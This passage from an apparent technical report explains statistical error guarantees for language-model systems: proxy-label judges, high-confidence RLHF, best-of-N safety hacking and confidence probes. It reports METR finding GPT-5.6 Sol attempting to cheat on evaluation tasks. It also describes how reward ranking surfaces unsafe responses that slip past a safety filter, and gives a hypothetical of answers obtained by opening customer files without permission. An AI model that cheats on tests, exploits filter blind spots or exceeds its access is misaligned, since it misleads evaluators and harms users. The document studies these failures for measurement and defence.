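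### Testing for exchangeability

A company could also test whether the assumption has failed. Suppose it has 500 calibration prompts and 100 live ones, and counts the hard prompts among the live ones. It then mixes all 600 together, picks 100 at random, counts again, and repeats this many times. If the prompts are exchangeable, the live batch is statistically no different from the random ones, so its count has at most a 5 percent chance of landing among the highest 5 percent, and a count that high is evidence of a shift.

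For a continuous stream of cases, Vovk and his collaborators proposed a test in 2003 that works like a series of bets. Each new case gets a rank among all the cases before it. Under exchangeability, every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were. The company starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the next rank will be unusually high or low. If exchangeability holds and the odds are fair, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 percent. The company can therefore reject exchangeability if the money reaches 20 units, with at most that chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

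A rejection doesn't show that the error rate has gone up. Bista and colleagues' email sources would fail almost any such test, but the false-alarm rate stayed within its target in several directions. The company would still need labels to find out whether the shift matters.

Passing a test shows even less, because the test may have too little data to detect a shift. Suppose the company labels 100 randomly chosen live cases and tests whether the joint error is above 10 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance level, it can conclude this only if it finds at least 16 errors. A system with a true joint error of 16 percent produces that many only slightly more than half the time, so the test would often miss the shift in the running example. A test that uses only prompts can also miss a concept shift, because such a shift can leave the prompts unchanged.

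Even unlimited data could not show that future prompts will resemble past ones. Prompts might remain exchangeable forever, or they might behave the same way until midnight and then change. The company's data from before midnight have the same distribution in both cases, so any test on those data is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. A test that rarely raises a false alarm when prompts remain exchangeable will therefore just as rarely detect the coming change. The belief that tomorrow's prompts will resemble today's has to come from knowledge of the users and the system.

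### Warning signs that need no labels

Some signs of a shift are visible in the system's own output. In Li's experiment, the error allowance for the first stage was 5 percent. An empty set always counts as a miss, so under exchangeability no more than about 5 percent of the sets should have been empty. At least 96 percent were, and an operator could have noticed this within the first few dozen cases, before anyone had checked a label. For the assistant, the equivalent sign is a sudden change in the answer rate. If the system withheld 30 percent of its answers during calibration and now withholds 60 percent, the live prompts probably differ from the calibration prompts.

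Such signs appear only when the model is less confident on unfamiliar cases, and it may not be. In Zhou and Wang's artificial groups, with the exact binomial bound and a 10 percent target, the system answered 64 percent of cases when calibration included every group and 62 percent when it faced new groups. An operator watching the answer rate would have seen little sign that the share of runs missing the target had risen from 0 to 27 percent. To catch such a shift, the company has to keep labelling random samples of live cases.

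## Labels that stand in for human judgement

Labelling live cases by hand is slow and expensive, so the company in the running example may have a second language model do it. A label from a model or an automatic metric, used in place of human judgement, is a proxy label. CheXbert's comparisons of X-ray reports are also proxy labels. The theorems behind statistical guarantees bound the expected value of whatever loss is recorded in the calibration data, whether or not people supplied the labels. If a judge model supplied them, the theorems bound how often the system releases an answer that the judge would reject.

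Suppose the judge misses half of all unacceptable answers and never rejects an acceptable one. When 6 percent of prompts end in a released, unacceptable answer, the judge's labels give an error rate of 3 percent. Across the 500 prompts, conformal risk control with a 10 percent target lets the system release up to 49 answers that the judge rejects. If it released 49, about 98 prompts would end in a released answer that people find unacceptable, a true joint error of close to 20 percent. More judge labels wouldn't help, because the estimate would converge to half the true error rate.

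The judge's false alarms do less damage than its misses, which void the guarantee as a claim about human judgement. Each false alarm adds to the error count, which raises the threshold and lowers the answer rate, but the bound on truly unacceptable answers still holds.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the company knows how often the judge is wrong, it can work back to the true rate. Let p be the true rate of violations, a the false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable answers that the judge rejects) and b the miss rate (the share of unacceptable answers that it accepts). The judge then reports the rate

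q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

With q = 3 percent, a = 0 and b = 0.5, the formula returns 6 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. The judge must do better than random guessing, so a + b must be below 1, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. When a + b is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable.

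When violations are rare, a small error in the estimate of how often a judge rejects acceptable answers can greatly change the inferred violation rate. If the judge in the example rejects 1 percent of acceptable answers, a reported violation rate of 3 percent corresponds to a true rate of 4.1 percent. If it rejects 3 percent of them, the true rate is zero, because all the reported violations are false alarms.

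The miss rate is hard to estimate for a different reason. It can only be measured on actual violations, and at a true violation rate of 6 percent, people have to label about 500 random cases to find 30. If the judge caught 15 of those 30, a 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 31 to 69 percent, so the corrected violation rate could be from 4.4 to 9.6 percent.

The formula also assumes that a and b are the same in deployment as in the sample used to measure them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it used a judge to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on 164 pairs and applied the correction to 65,704. None of the 164 pairs had two human reviewers, and the researchers call the transfer to such pairs "a plausible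 but untested assumption".

Choosing a threshold can break the assumption even when nothing else changes. The system releases the answers it is most confident about, and the judge may also miss mistakes that are confident and fluent. Suppose the judge misses half of all unacceptable answers but 80 percent of those that clear the threshold. A reported joint error of 3 percent then means a true joint error of 15 percent. The company therefore needs to know the judge's miss rate among released answers.

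A report of zero violations is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored conversational agents handling transactions in a live product, and found that it detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper argues that when such a judge reports 0 percent, only independent human labels can bound the true rate. That claim would be too strong if the judge caught a fifth of all individual failures, because zero rejections among 500 random cases would then put the true rate below 2.3 percent with 90 percent confidence. But a judge that recognises one pattern in five may never reject the pattern that is occurring.

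### High-confidence RLHF

Some methods define the guarantee itself in terms of a proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical safety test to this process.

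Their method is a Seldonian algorithm. The user states a limit on undesirable behaviour and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm returns a solution only if the data show, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, that the solution respects the limit.

The method first splits the prompts into a set for training a candidate model and an independent set for testing it. An algorithm in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early paper on the Seldonian approach, splits its data the same way.

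Next, the method trains the candidate to earn a high reward for helpfulness while keeping its cost low. The cost is a score from another learned model, which Chittepu and colleagues trained on pairs of responses labelled to show which was more harmful. During training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below a limit τ. This constraint is deliberately pessimistic, to give the candidate some margin in the later test.

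In the safety test, the candidate responds to m held-out prompts and the cost model scores each response. If C̄ is the average score, s is the standard deviation and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution, the upper bound on the expected cost is

U = C̄ + t·s/√m.

The algorithm returns the candidate if U ≤ τ and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". Suppose τ is 0, δ is 0.1, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 5. With 1,000 test prompts, U is about −0.3 and the candidate passes. With 100 prompts, U is about 0.15, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", even though the average cost is the same.

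Returning No Solution Found counts as safe by definition. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that a Seldonian algorithm could meet its guarantee trivially by returning it every time. The definition also does not specify what the company does next. If the company goes back to its old model, the theorem does not show that the old model is safe.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns a model whose expected cost exceeds τ with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples, and that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training. The guarantee applies to the average score from the learned cost model, not to harm as people judge it.

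The average score can be below zero even when many responses are harmful. If 90 responses score −2 and 10 score +10, the average is −0.8, although the cost model rates a tenth of the responses as harmful. The zero point is also partly arbitrary. The cost model is trained on comparisons, and its training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would fit the human labels equally well, but it would turn an average of −2 into +3 and could reverse the result of the safety test. Safe RLHF has extra loss terms that push scores up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones, which helps to fix the zero point. Chittepu and colleagues extended Safe RLHF but left these terms out.

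When the researchers ran their main check of the guarantee, with δ set to 10 percent, none of 30 trials returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5 percent. But the researchers used the cost model to decide which models were unsafe, so the experiment tests the statistics and can't reveal errors in the cost model. They also made a comparison without the cost model, asking GPT-4 which responses to 100 new prompts were less harmful. GPT-4 preferred their model in 46 percent of cases and a model trained with Safe RLHF in 29 percent, and the rest were ties. This is useful evidence of an improvement, but GPT-4 is also a proxy for human judgement, and the comparison doesn't show how often either model is harmful.

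### Dependencies between the proxy and the test

Models often replace people in training as well as in testing. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons that people make in RLHF. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, RLAIF can match RLHF on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, but bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort what the system learns.

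Two workshop papers at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, examine how such labels affect statistical guarantees. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* places many existing methods in one proof framework and argues that learned evaluators and inferred feedback can create dependencies that the proofs don't allow. A system may then appear certified while it violates its safety constraint. *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment* makes a related argument about fairness constraints. It focuses on training data that combine several sources, as in RLAIF, where the gap between proxy feedback and the truth undermines the usual guarantees. Both papers derive conditions sufficient to restore valid certification.

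In the running example, such a dependency could arise if the company tunes its judge on the same 500 prompts that it uses for calibration. The judge will then probably agree with people more often on those prompts than on new ones. The labels also share a source of error. Suppose the judge's reported rate is off by an unknown amount, typically around 2 percentage points. At an error rate of 10 percent, random sampling adds about 1.3 points of uncertainty with 500 labels and 0.13 points with 50,000. The judge's error stays at around 2 points in both cases, and a confidence interval that treats the labels as independent measurements of the truth does not include it.

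*ProxyGuard* (2026), which deals with data released in place of an original dataset, sets out conditions that rule out such overlap. Researchers must fix the design of the audit before they see any results and draw a random sample from the population the claim is about. They must not use that sample to build the proxy, fit the model or choose the threshold. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) adopts a similar rule for engineers who use a model's predictions to search for new designs. They may train the model on any data, but they should certify a design only with true measurements taken in the region the search has reached.

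Where the measurements are taken matters because a search can steer towards the proxy's mistakes. In high-confidence RLHF, the same cost model guides the candidate's training and scores its safety test. Using separate prompts for the test keeps the candidate from learning the test set, but it can still learn to write the kinds of harmful response that the cost model mistakenly gives a low score.

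### Safety hacking

The same thing can happen without any training. Best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve a model's answers, generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Developers can add a safety filter before the ranking. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe.

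The filter lets through some unsafe responses by mistake. If the reward model tends to give those responses unusually high scores, a larger N makes it more likely that one of them wins. For any score t, let A be the probability that a single response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B be the same probability for an unsafe response. Wachi and colleagues prove that

P(unsafe response returned) ≥ (1 − A)ᴺ − (1 − A − B)ᴺ.

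The term (1 − A)ᴺ is the probability that no safe response among the N passes the filter and scores above t. Subtracting (1 − A − B)ᴺ removes the cases where no response at all, safe or unsafe, does so. In the remaining cases, only unsafe responses pass the filter and score above t, so the system returns one of them. If A is 0 and B is 1 percent, the bound is 63 percent for 100 samples and 99 percent for 500.

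Another theorem describes what happens as N grows very large. Suppose t can be raised with N so that the expected number of safe responses above t falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. Then the probability of returning an unsafe response approaches 1. This can happen even if the filter and the reward model are very accurate on average. In one constructed example, only one response in 1,000 is unsafe and passes the filter, but drawing about 2,300 samples gives a 90 percent chance of returning such a response.

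The measured effect was much smaller. Wachi and colleagues used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, generated 256 responses to each with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and filtered them with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1 percent with one sample to 13.4 percent with 256. With Skywork, another reward model, it fell to 6.8 percent. The responses and the filter were the same, so the difference came from how the two reward models ranked the responses that passed the filter.

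Every response the system returned had passed Llama Guard. A company that also used Llama Guard to label the responses would therefore report a violation rate of zero for every value of N. The researchers used a different classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, to decide which responses were unsafe. They don't treat its labels as ground truth, and strictly speaking their figures measure how often the two classifiers disagreed.

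Wachi and colleagues also tested a selection rule that stays closer to a random choice among the accepted responses. This limits how much the ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has already accepted. With Skywork and 256 samples, the rule returned unsafe responses 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for ordinary best-of-N.

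### Deciding what counts as a failure

People may agree on what a system did but disagree on how to score it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's "50 percent time horizon", or how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more attempts to cheat by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

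The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts, as R&D World reported:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours and still excluded the 11.3 hours that the standard rule gave. METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

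An error guarantee depends on the same kind of decision, though a rate between 0 and 100 percent can't change as much. Suppose the assistant releases 350 answers, of which 35 are wrong and another 28 are right only because the system read customer files it had no permission to open. The selective risk is 10 percent if those 28 count as acceptable, 18 percent if they count as unacceptable and 10.9 percent if the company leaves them out. A calibration method gives a valid threshold for any of these rules, so the company has to choose the one that matches what it means by an acceptable answer, preferably before it sees the results.

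### When people disagree

Human labels are themselves an approximation when people disagree about what is acceptable. A common solution is to ask several annotators and take the majority vote, but this discards the size of the minority. If 30 percent of people would object to every answer the system gives, a large panel would label every answer acceptable. The guaranteed error rate could then be near zero even though almost a third of users objected to the answers they got.

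With small panels, the reported error rate also depends on the number of annotators. Suppose 40 percent of people would object to a particular answer. One randomly chosen annotator rejects it 40 percent of the time, a majority of three rejects it 35 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15 percent of the time. A company could therefore lower its reported error rate by hiring more annotators, even if the answers stayed the same.

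A company can instead use the share of annotators who object to a released answer as the loss on that answer. This loss lies between 0 and 1 and can't rise as the threshold gets stricter, so conformal risk control applies to it. A 10 percent target then means there is at most a 10 percent chance that the system releases an answer to which a randomly chosen person objects. That person must come from the same population as the annotators, and a panel of the company's own staff is unlikely to represent the system's users. A majority vote may still be better when a question has a factual answer and annotators differ because they make mistakes. For questions of taste or values, the disagreement is part of what the company needs to measure.

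### Combining a few human labels with many proxy labels

Proxy labels can still add precision to a small sample of human ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates, Fannjiang, Jordan and Zrnic introduced in 2023, combines the two without assuming that the judge is accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a later version, which estimates the true rate as

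p̂ = (human rate on the small sample) + w × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample),

where the weight w is chosen to reduce the variance. If the two samples come from the same population, the judge's rate has the same expected value in both, so the term in brackets averages to zero however poor the judge is. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the human labels to stand on their own.

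Suppose people label 500 random cases and find 30 violations, or 6 percent. The judge catches 15 of them and raises no false alarms, so it reports a rate of 3 percent on the same cases. On another 20,000 cases it reports 2.8 percent. With w = 1, the estimate is 6 + (2.8 − 3) = 5.8 percent. The standard error is about 0.77 percentage points, compared with 1.06 for the 500 human labels alone. Although the judge misses half of the violations, it reduces the standard error as much as roughly 440 extra human labels would. Even a million judge labels would hardly reduce it further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 cases that people checked.

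To use this for a guarantee, the company could compute an upper confidence bound on the corrected rate at each threshold and use it in fixed-sequence testing instead of the binomial bound. But the usual interval relies on a normal approximation, which is rough with only 15 misses, so the company would lose the exactness of the binomial calculation.

The human-labelled cases must be a random sample of the outputs that the judge labels, and the company must not have used them to tune the judge. If the system uses best-of-N sampling, people need to label the responses that win the ranking. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a company can instead reuse a judge's error rates from one system on another, but only if it assumes that the judge errs equally often on both.

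Getting both kinds of label for the same cases can be difficult. *proxymate* (2026) describes a tool that Meta uses to check whether quick proxy metrics can replace slower ones. Often nobody had logged the proxy in advance, or the two measurements were stored in separate data systems. Once the researchers had matched them, the main benefit in several applications was rejecting proxies that would otherwise have been used.

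## Confidence scores that are assumed to keep their meaning on new tasks

Even with accurate human labels, the company in the running example depends on its confidence score to decide which answers to release. If live cases are exchangeable with the calibration set, a poor score can't break the guarantee. The calibration method just sets a stricter threshold, so the system answers fewer questions.

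In an experiment by Jung and colleagues, language models judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, with a target of 80 percent agreement with humans. A group of judges that included GPT-4 gave a verdict on 77.6 percent of the pairs and met the target in 90.5 percent of random splits. A weaker group without GPT-4 gave a verdict on only 68.3 percent of the pairs but met the target about as often, in 90.8 percent of splits.

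If the company calibrates a confidence threshold on billing questions and then uses it for legal questions, it has to assume that an answer with a given score is as likely to be wrong on legal questions as on billing questions.

If this link between score and error holds, the company can detect any remaining problem from the scores. Suppose answers that score between 0.90 and 0.95 are wrong 14 percent of the time, and answers above 0.95 are wrong 2 percent of the time. If half of the released billing answers fall in each band, the selective risk is 8 percent. If 90 percent of the released legal answers fall in the lower band, the selective risk rises to 12.8 percent. The company can calculate this without legal labels and raise the threshold. But if the link changes, which is a concept shift, the company may not be able to detect the problem from the scores.

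### Two tasks with identical scores

Suppose the scores have the same distribution on billing questions and legal questions. For each task, the system answers 500 questions and releases the 200 answers that score at least 0.9. On billing questions, 10 of the 200 released answers are wrong, or 5 percent. The binomial upper bound on the error rate is 7.6 percent, so the threshold meets the 10 percent target. On legal questions, 50 of the 200 are wrong, or 25 percent.

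The answer rate, average score and whole histogram of scores are the same for both tasks, so no check on the scores can reveal the difference. A check on the text or the model's internal activations could easily distinguish legal questions from billing questions, but it couldn't show that the legal answers are wrong more often.

Suppose the residents of two countries ask a company's model the same legal questions and get the same answers with the same scores. In one country, 5 percent of the high-scoring answers misstate the law, and in the other, 25 percent do. Only the law differs, and the company's logs don't record it, so any statistic computed from the logs has the same distribution in both countries. An alarm that goes off 5 percent of the time in the first country also goes off 5 percent of the time in the second. An estimate of the error rate is also the same in both, so it must be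 at least 10 percentage points off in one of them.

Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because the argument holds for logs of any size. A method that estimates accuracy without labels needs a further assumption, for example that the model's repeated answers to a question disagree more often when it is wrong. Checking that assumption on legal questions requires labels.

Staff can distinguish an error rate of 25 percent from one of 5 percent by checking a small sample. If they check 30 randomly chosen legal answers that score above the threshold, they will find at least four errors about 96 percent of the time at the higher rate and about 6 percent of the time at the lower rate.

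### Calibration error and ranking

Researchers measure two properties of a confidence score, calibration and ranking. A score is well calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that 90 percent of answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

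ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80 of them right, and gives another 100 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.075.

Confidence scores rank answers well when right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

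If a company sets and uses a threshold on the same task, the number of answers it can release depends only on how the scores rank them. Subtracting 0.05 from every score would change the calibration error, but the threshold would also fall by 0.05, so the system would release the same answers. Calibration matters when the company uses the threshold on a new task. If a score of 0.9 meant a 10 percent chance of error on every task, and every other score were equally accurate, the company could release all answers scoring at least 0.9 on any task without exceeding a 10 percent error rate.

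A model can be well calibrated on a mixture of tasks but poorly calibrated on each one. If its scores are too low on billing questions and too high on legal ones, the errors can cancel out, leaving a calibration error of zero for the two together. Well-calibrated scores can also be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right on 70 percent of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, its calibration error is zero, but all its answers fall on the same side of any threshold.

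### A judge that escalates when it is unsure

Jung and colleagues' 2024 method uses models from that time, but it shows how a better confidence score improves a guarantee. Their judge reads a prompt and two responses, picks one, and estimates how likely people are to agree. Its verdict counts only if this confidence reaches a threshold, which Jung and colleagues set by fixed-sequence testing with the binomial bound.

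They first tried two standard confidence scores: the probability the model assigned to its verdict and the confidence it stated as a number when asked. On AlpacaEval, a collection of human preferences between assistants' answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72.4 percent of pairs. Both scores were overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.217 for the probability and 0.215 for the stated confidence.

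Their replacement, Simulated Annotators, imitates a panel of people using up to five example judgements from each of up to five human annotators. It prompts the model once per annotator, with that person's examples, and averages the probabilities the model gives to each response. The confidence is the average for the winning response, so it is low when the simulated annotators disagree. This reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on AlpacaEval from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

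Most of the improvement in calibration probably comes from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating particular people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' judgements with random ones, the calibration error still fell to 0.113, about 85 percent of the full improvement.

Three judges are arranged in a cascade to save money. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges each pair first and passes it to GPT-3.5-turbo if its confidence is too low. GPT-3.5-turbo can pass it on to GPT-4-turbo, which can decline to judge. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the examples that the earlier judges declined to judge. Each calibration may fail with probability δ/3, so the chance that any of the three fails is at most δ. The cascade's overall rate of disagreement with people is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so if each judge meets the target, the cascade does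 too.

In the test on summaries, the cascade met its 90 percent agreement target in 90.8 percent of random splits. It judged 55.7 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4-turbo made fewer than half of those judgements. Setting the threshold to 0.9, as if a score of 0.9 meant a 90 percent chance of agreement, worked much worse. GPT-4-turbo alone then met the target in 42 percent of splits, and the cascade never did.

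Jung and colleagues also tested the method under one kind of shift, by splitting a collection of chatbot conversations so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and test sets. The cascade still met every target from 70 to 90 percent agreement in more than 90 percent of runs. With an 85 percent target, its answer rate fell from 63.2 to 55.4 percent.

This is useful evidence for anyone judging the output of new models. But the judges' task and the source of the conversations stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether a threshold calibrated on chat replies would work on summaries.

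### Probes tested at five levels of shift

Studies of probes provide more direct evidence about new tasks. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's output is correct. It takes little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes in a test framework called ProbeDrift. They trained each probe on one of five kinds of data, then tested it on one of six datasets, three with short answers and three with long ones. Each probe had 1,800 training examples, so only the source of the examples changed.

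They used the prediction-rejection ratio to measure how well a confidence score ranks answers. The method rejects a model's answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of the answers that remain. For a model that is right 70 percent of the time, the average quality over the whole process is 0.70 if the order is random, and about 0.95 if every wrong answer is rejected first. The ratio is the fraction of this gap that a score closes. A score that achieves 0.80 has a ratio of (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.95 − 0.70) = 0.4. A ratio of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative ratio is worse than chance.

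The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. The probe is a small neural network that reads activations from the model's middle layer. The last row gives a simpler score, the probability the model assigns to its whole answer.

| Score and training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Probe, a range of other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
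| Probe, one other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Probe, several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Probe, one dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Sequence probability, no training | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe loses between a quarter and more than half of its ranking ability when it has not seen the test dataset. On long answers, it falls close to chance. The order of the three harder settings may be partly noise, since each probe's main results come from a single training run. Some other designs did worse. One of them, a transformer-based probe that uses the model's attention patterns, also scored 0.63 on familiar short answers but fell to −0.36 after training on one dataset from a different task, so using it to reject answers would have been worse than rejecting them at random.

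Some of the apparent collapse on long answers may be due to the proxy labels. Stacey and colleagues mainly used AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, which agreed only weakly with a human reader on long-document summaries. When a language model judged correctness instead, the middle-layer probe kept more of its ability, with ratios of 0.31 to 0.55 on unfamiliar short answers and 0.08 to 0.14 on unfamiliar long ones.

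The sequence probability is the product of the model's probabilities for each token in an answer. It needs no training, so training on the wrong dataset can't affect it. On short answers, it ranked outputs better than almost every probe that hadn't seen the test dataset. However, a ratio of 0.57 measures only how well a score ranks answers within each dataset, not whether a threshold would work on a new task. Because the token probabilities are multiplied, longer answers tend to score lower. A threshold calibrated on one-word answers would probably block most full-sentence answers, whether or not they were correct.

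Some design choices had almost no effect on familiar data and a large effect elsewhere. In a smaller set of tests, a probe that averaged activations over the whole response had a ratio of 0.58 on familiar data, and one that read only the final token had 0.57. When the probes were trained on a different task, the ratios fell to 0.25 and 0.09. A company that tested both probes only on its calibration task would have had no reason to prefer either.

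Stacey and colleagues used these results to build a hybrid score that gives more weight to sequence probability the further a case is from the probe's training data. On unfamiliar short answers, its ratio stayed between 0.57 and 0.61. The hybrid score didn't help on long answers, where sequence probability was no better than chance.

### Why the link between score and error changes

Stacey and colleagues found that simple probes can work well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The model's activations contain information about correctness, but its form changes from one dataset to another. A lack of information therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason probes fail on new tasks.

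A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. Some researchers had suggested that a single direction might separate right answers from wrong ones on any subject, an idea known as the "geometry of truth". Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained separate probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and compared the probes' directions.

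Most pairs of probes pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between the two. Across all pairs, similarity in direction explained about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred. "Orthogonal" in the paper's title is a little too strong, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space this large would almost always be much closer to a right angle.

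Training on more tasks didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. Even the best combination found of the six existing directions, chosen using labels from the seventh task, did worse than the probe trained directly on that task. A more complex probe with 16 specialised parts did no better than a linear one.

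They then tested whether conformal prediction could control errors on the dataset left out of training. The target was a false positive rate of at most 30 percent, where a false positive is a wrong answer from the model that the probe endorses.

| Method | Mean false positive rate | 80th percentile | Correct answers endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
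| Conformal prediction for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the target on average, but in about a fifth of the tests the probe accepted 47 percent or more of the wrong answers. A company that applies its threshold to a single new task could get one of these bad results even though the average meets the target. If half of the answers on that task were wrong, and the probe accepted 47 percent of the wrong answers and 56 percent of the correct ones, then 46 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong.

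The multi-task method stayed below the target even at the 80th percentile, but it accepted fewer than a quarter of the correct answers. The method is designed to be calibrated on many separate tasks, but Azizian and colleagues had only a few, so they split each dataset into groups of 1,000 cases and treated each group as a task. Groups from one dataset are much more alike than different tasks are, so the method's formal guarantee probably doesn't extend to a truly new task.

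### Confidence that a model states in words

Confidence that a model states directly has a similar problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A threshold calibrated on easy questions is therefore likely to let through too many errors on hard ones. If a threshold is calibrated on hard questions and then used on easy ones, it is more likely to reject correct answers than to let through extra errors.

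Calibration also depends on the task format and what the model knows. *BAS* (2026), which scores stated confidence by how well it supports decisions, found that large models had almost no calibration error on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, but could be severely overconfident in harder settings, especially when they lacked a specific fact. More accurate models were not always better at judging their own accuracy, so upgrading a model may not improve its confidence scores.

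Researchers can train models to state better-calibrated confidence, but the improvement may not carry over to new tasks. *Confidence is Not Universal* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, identifies two families of tasks: reasoning, and finding or copying information from a text. Training on some tasks in a family improved confidence on others in the same family. Training across the two families made both calibration and accuracy worse.

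This may happen because a single number combines different kinds of doubt. When a model copies a date from a contract, the main risk is that it has found the wrong clause, whereas when it calculates a penalty from that date, the main risk is a mistake in the calculation. Training models to treat uncertainty about reasoning separately from uncertainty about locating the evidence restored transfer between the families. This solution depends on knowing which kinds of doubt matter. For example, a model could find the right clause and reason correctly from it, but still be wrong because the contract was out of date.

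### Cases where confidence transfers

In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues report more encouraging results for probes on models that judge pairs of responses. They trained the probes on about 23,000 examples, including human preferences in 121 languages and answers to questions on mathematics, science and coding. The judges had to state their uncertainty in words before giving a verdict, so the probes could use hedging words as well as other signals in the activations. Hedging tends to increase with uncertainty, but "probably" may correspond to different error rates on different tasks.

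The researchers then applied the probes to two benchmarks they had not used in training. On JudgeBench, which tests judges on difficult questions, calibration error across six judge models ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 for the probes and from 0.11 to 0.26 for stated confidence. The probes were better calibrated than stated confidence on every model, but their calibration worsened on the new data. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, the probe's calibration error rose from 0.025 on correctness questions like those in its training data to 0.077 on JudgeBench.

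The result was reversed on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, where stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe on all six models. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges, which are usually overconfident, were right often enough on this benchmark to match their stated confidence, while the probes were too cautious. With a fixed threshold, excess caution would lower the answer rate rather than raise the error rate, so the probes' failure on RewardBench is less serious for a guarantee than their calibration errors suggest.

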